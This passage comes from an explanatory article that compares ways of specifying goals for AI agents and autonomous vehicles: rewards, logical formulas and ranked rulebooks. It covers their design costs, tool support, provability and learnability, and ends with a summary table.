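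These results don't show that designers should use the most expressive formalism. The multi-objective forms are powerful partly because they can use an unlimited number of rewards. To get that full power, a designer might need one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 50,000 for an environment with 100 states and 5 actions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical algorithm can optimise the most expressive formalisms in general. They also consider only policies that depend on the current state, so some results might change for agents with memory.

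### What the combination costs

A combined specification has more parts to get wrong. In a risk-aware rulebook with 19 rules, the designer has to define a violation score, a risk measure and a threshold for each rule, which makes 57 decisions before ranking the rules. A weighted sum of the same 19 scores needs only 18 ratios between weights. Some of the extra decisions are useful because they make a hidden trade-off visible, but someone has to justify all of them. Small changes can also have large effects, as the collision threshold did in Wongpiromsarn's pedestrian example.

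The rulebook may also leave runs such as A and B incomparable, so an engineer or software has to complete the ranking. Unless the manufacturer publishes the completed ranking, the public rulebook won't fully explain what the car does.

Software support for combined specifications is also weaker. Model checkers such as PRISM can handle a few properties and costs together, but most optimisation tools and learning algorithms are built to optimise one number, so Halder and colleagues' planner first converts its ranked scores into one. Methods for learning goals from human judgements nearly always assume a Markov reward. Subramani and colleagues found only preliminary work on learning reward machines, LTL formulas or average rewards from such judgements, so designers of combined specifications have to write most of theirs by hand.

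Using a single formalism also often leads engineers to test a specification when they could have proved part of it. On a finite model, a checker can prove "never collide" for every run. But the ScenicRules benchmark also scores each collision by its kinetic energy, which takes a detailed simulation of the vehicles to calculate, so its results come from simulated runs rather than proofs. Engineers can still prove the most important formula separately, but the proof won't cover how the car chooses between failures when it can't satisfy that formula.

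| | Reward alone | Formula alone | Combined specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on one run | A number with no pass mark | Pass or fail | Pass or fail for each property, and a score for each rule |
| When every option breaks a requirement | Ranks the options by the chosen weights | Leaves them tied | Ranks them by priority, but may leave some incomparable |
| Trade-offs | Allowed everywhere, at rates the weights imply | None | Allowed only between rules of equal rank, or below a threshold |
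| Adding a requirement | May change which policy is best | Leaves existing proofs valid | Safe at the bottom of the ranking, risky elsewhere |
| Proof | Possible on a model, usually of an expected value | Possible on a model, for every run | Possible for a few properties and costs, otherwise testing |
| Learning from samples | Guarantees exist for discounted rewards | Guarantees in every environment only for formulas with a deadline | Depends on the parts, with few general results |
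| Tools | Nearly all learning and optimisation software | Mature model checkers | A few model checkers and research prototypes |
| What the designer must defend | The weights and the scales of the scores | The exact wording and any numerical limits | The wording, scores, thresholds and priorities |
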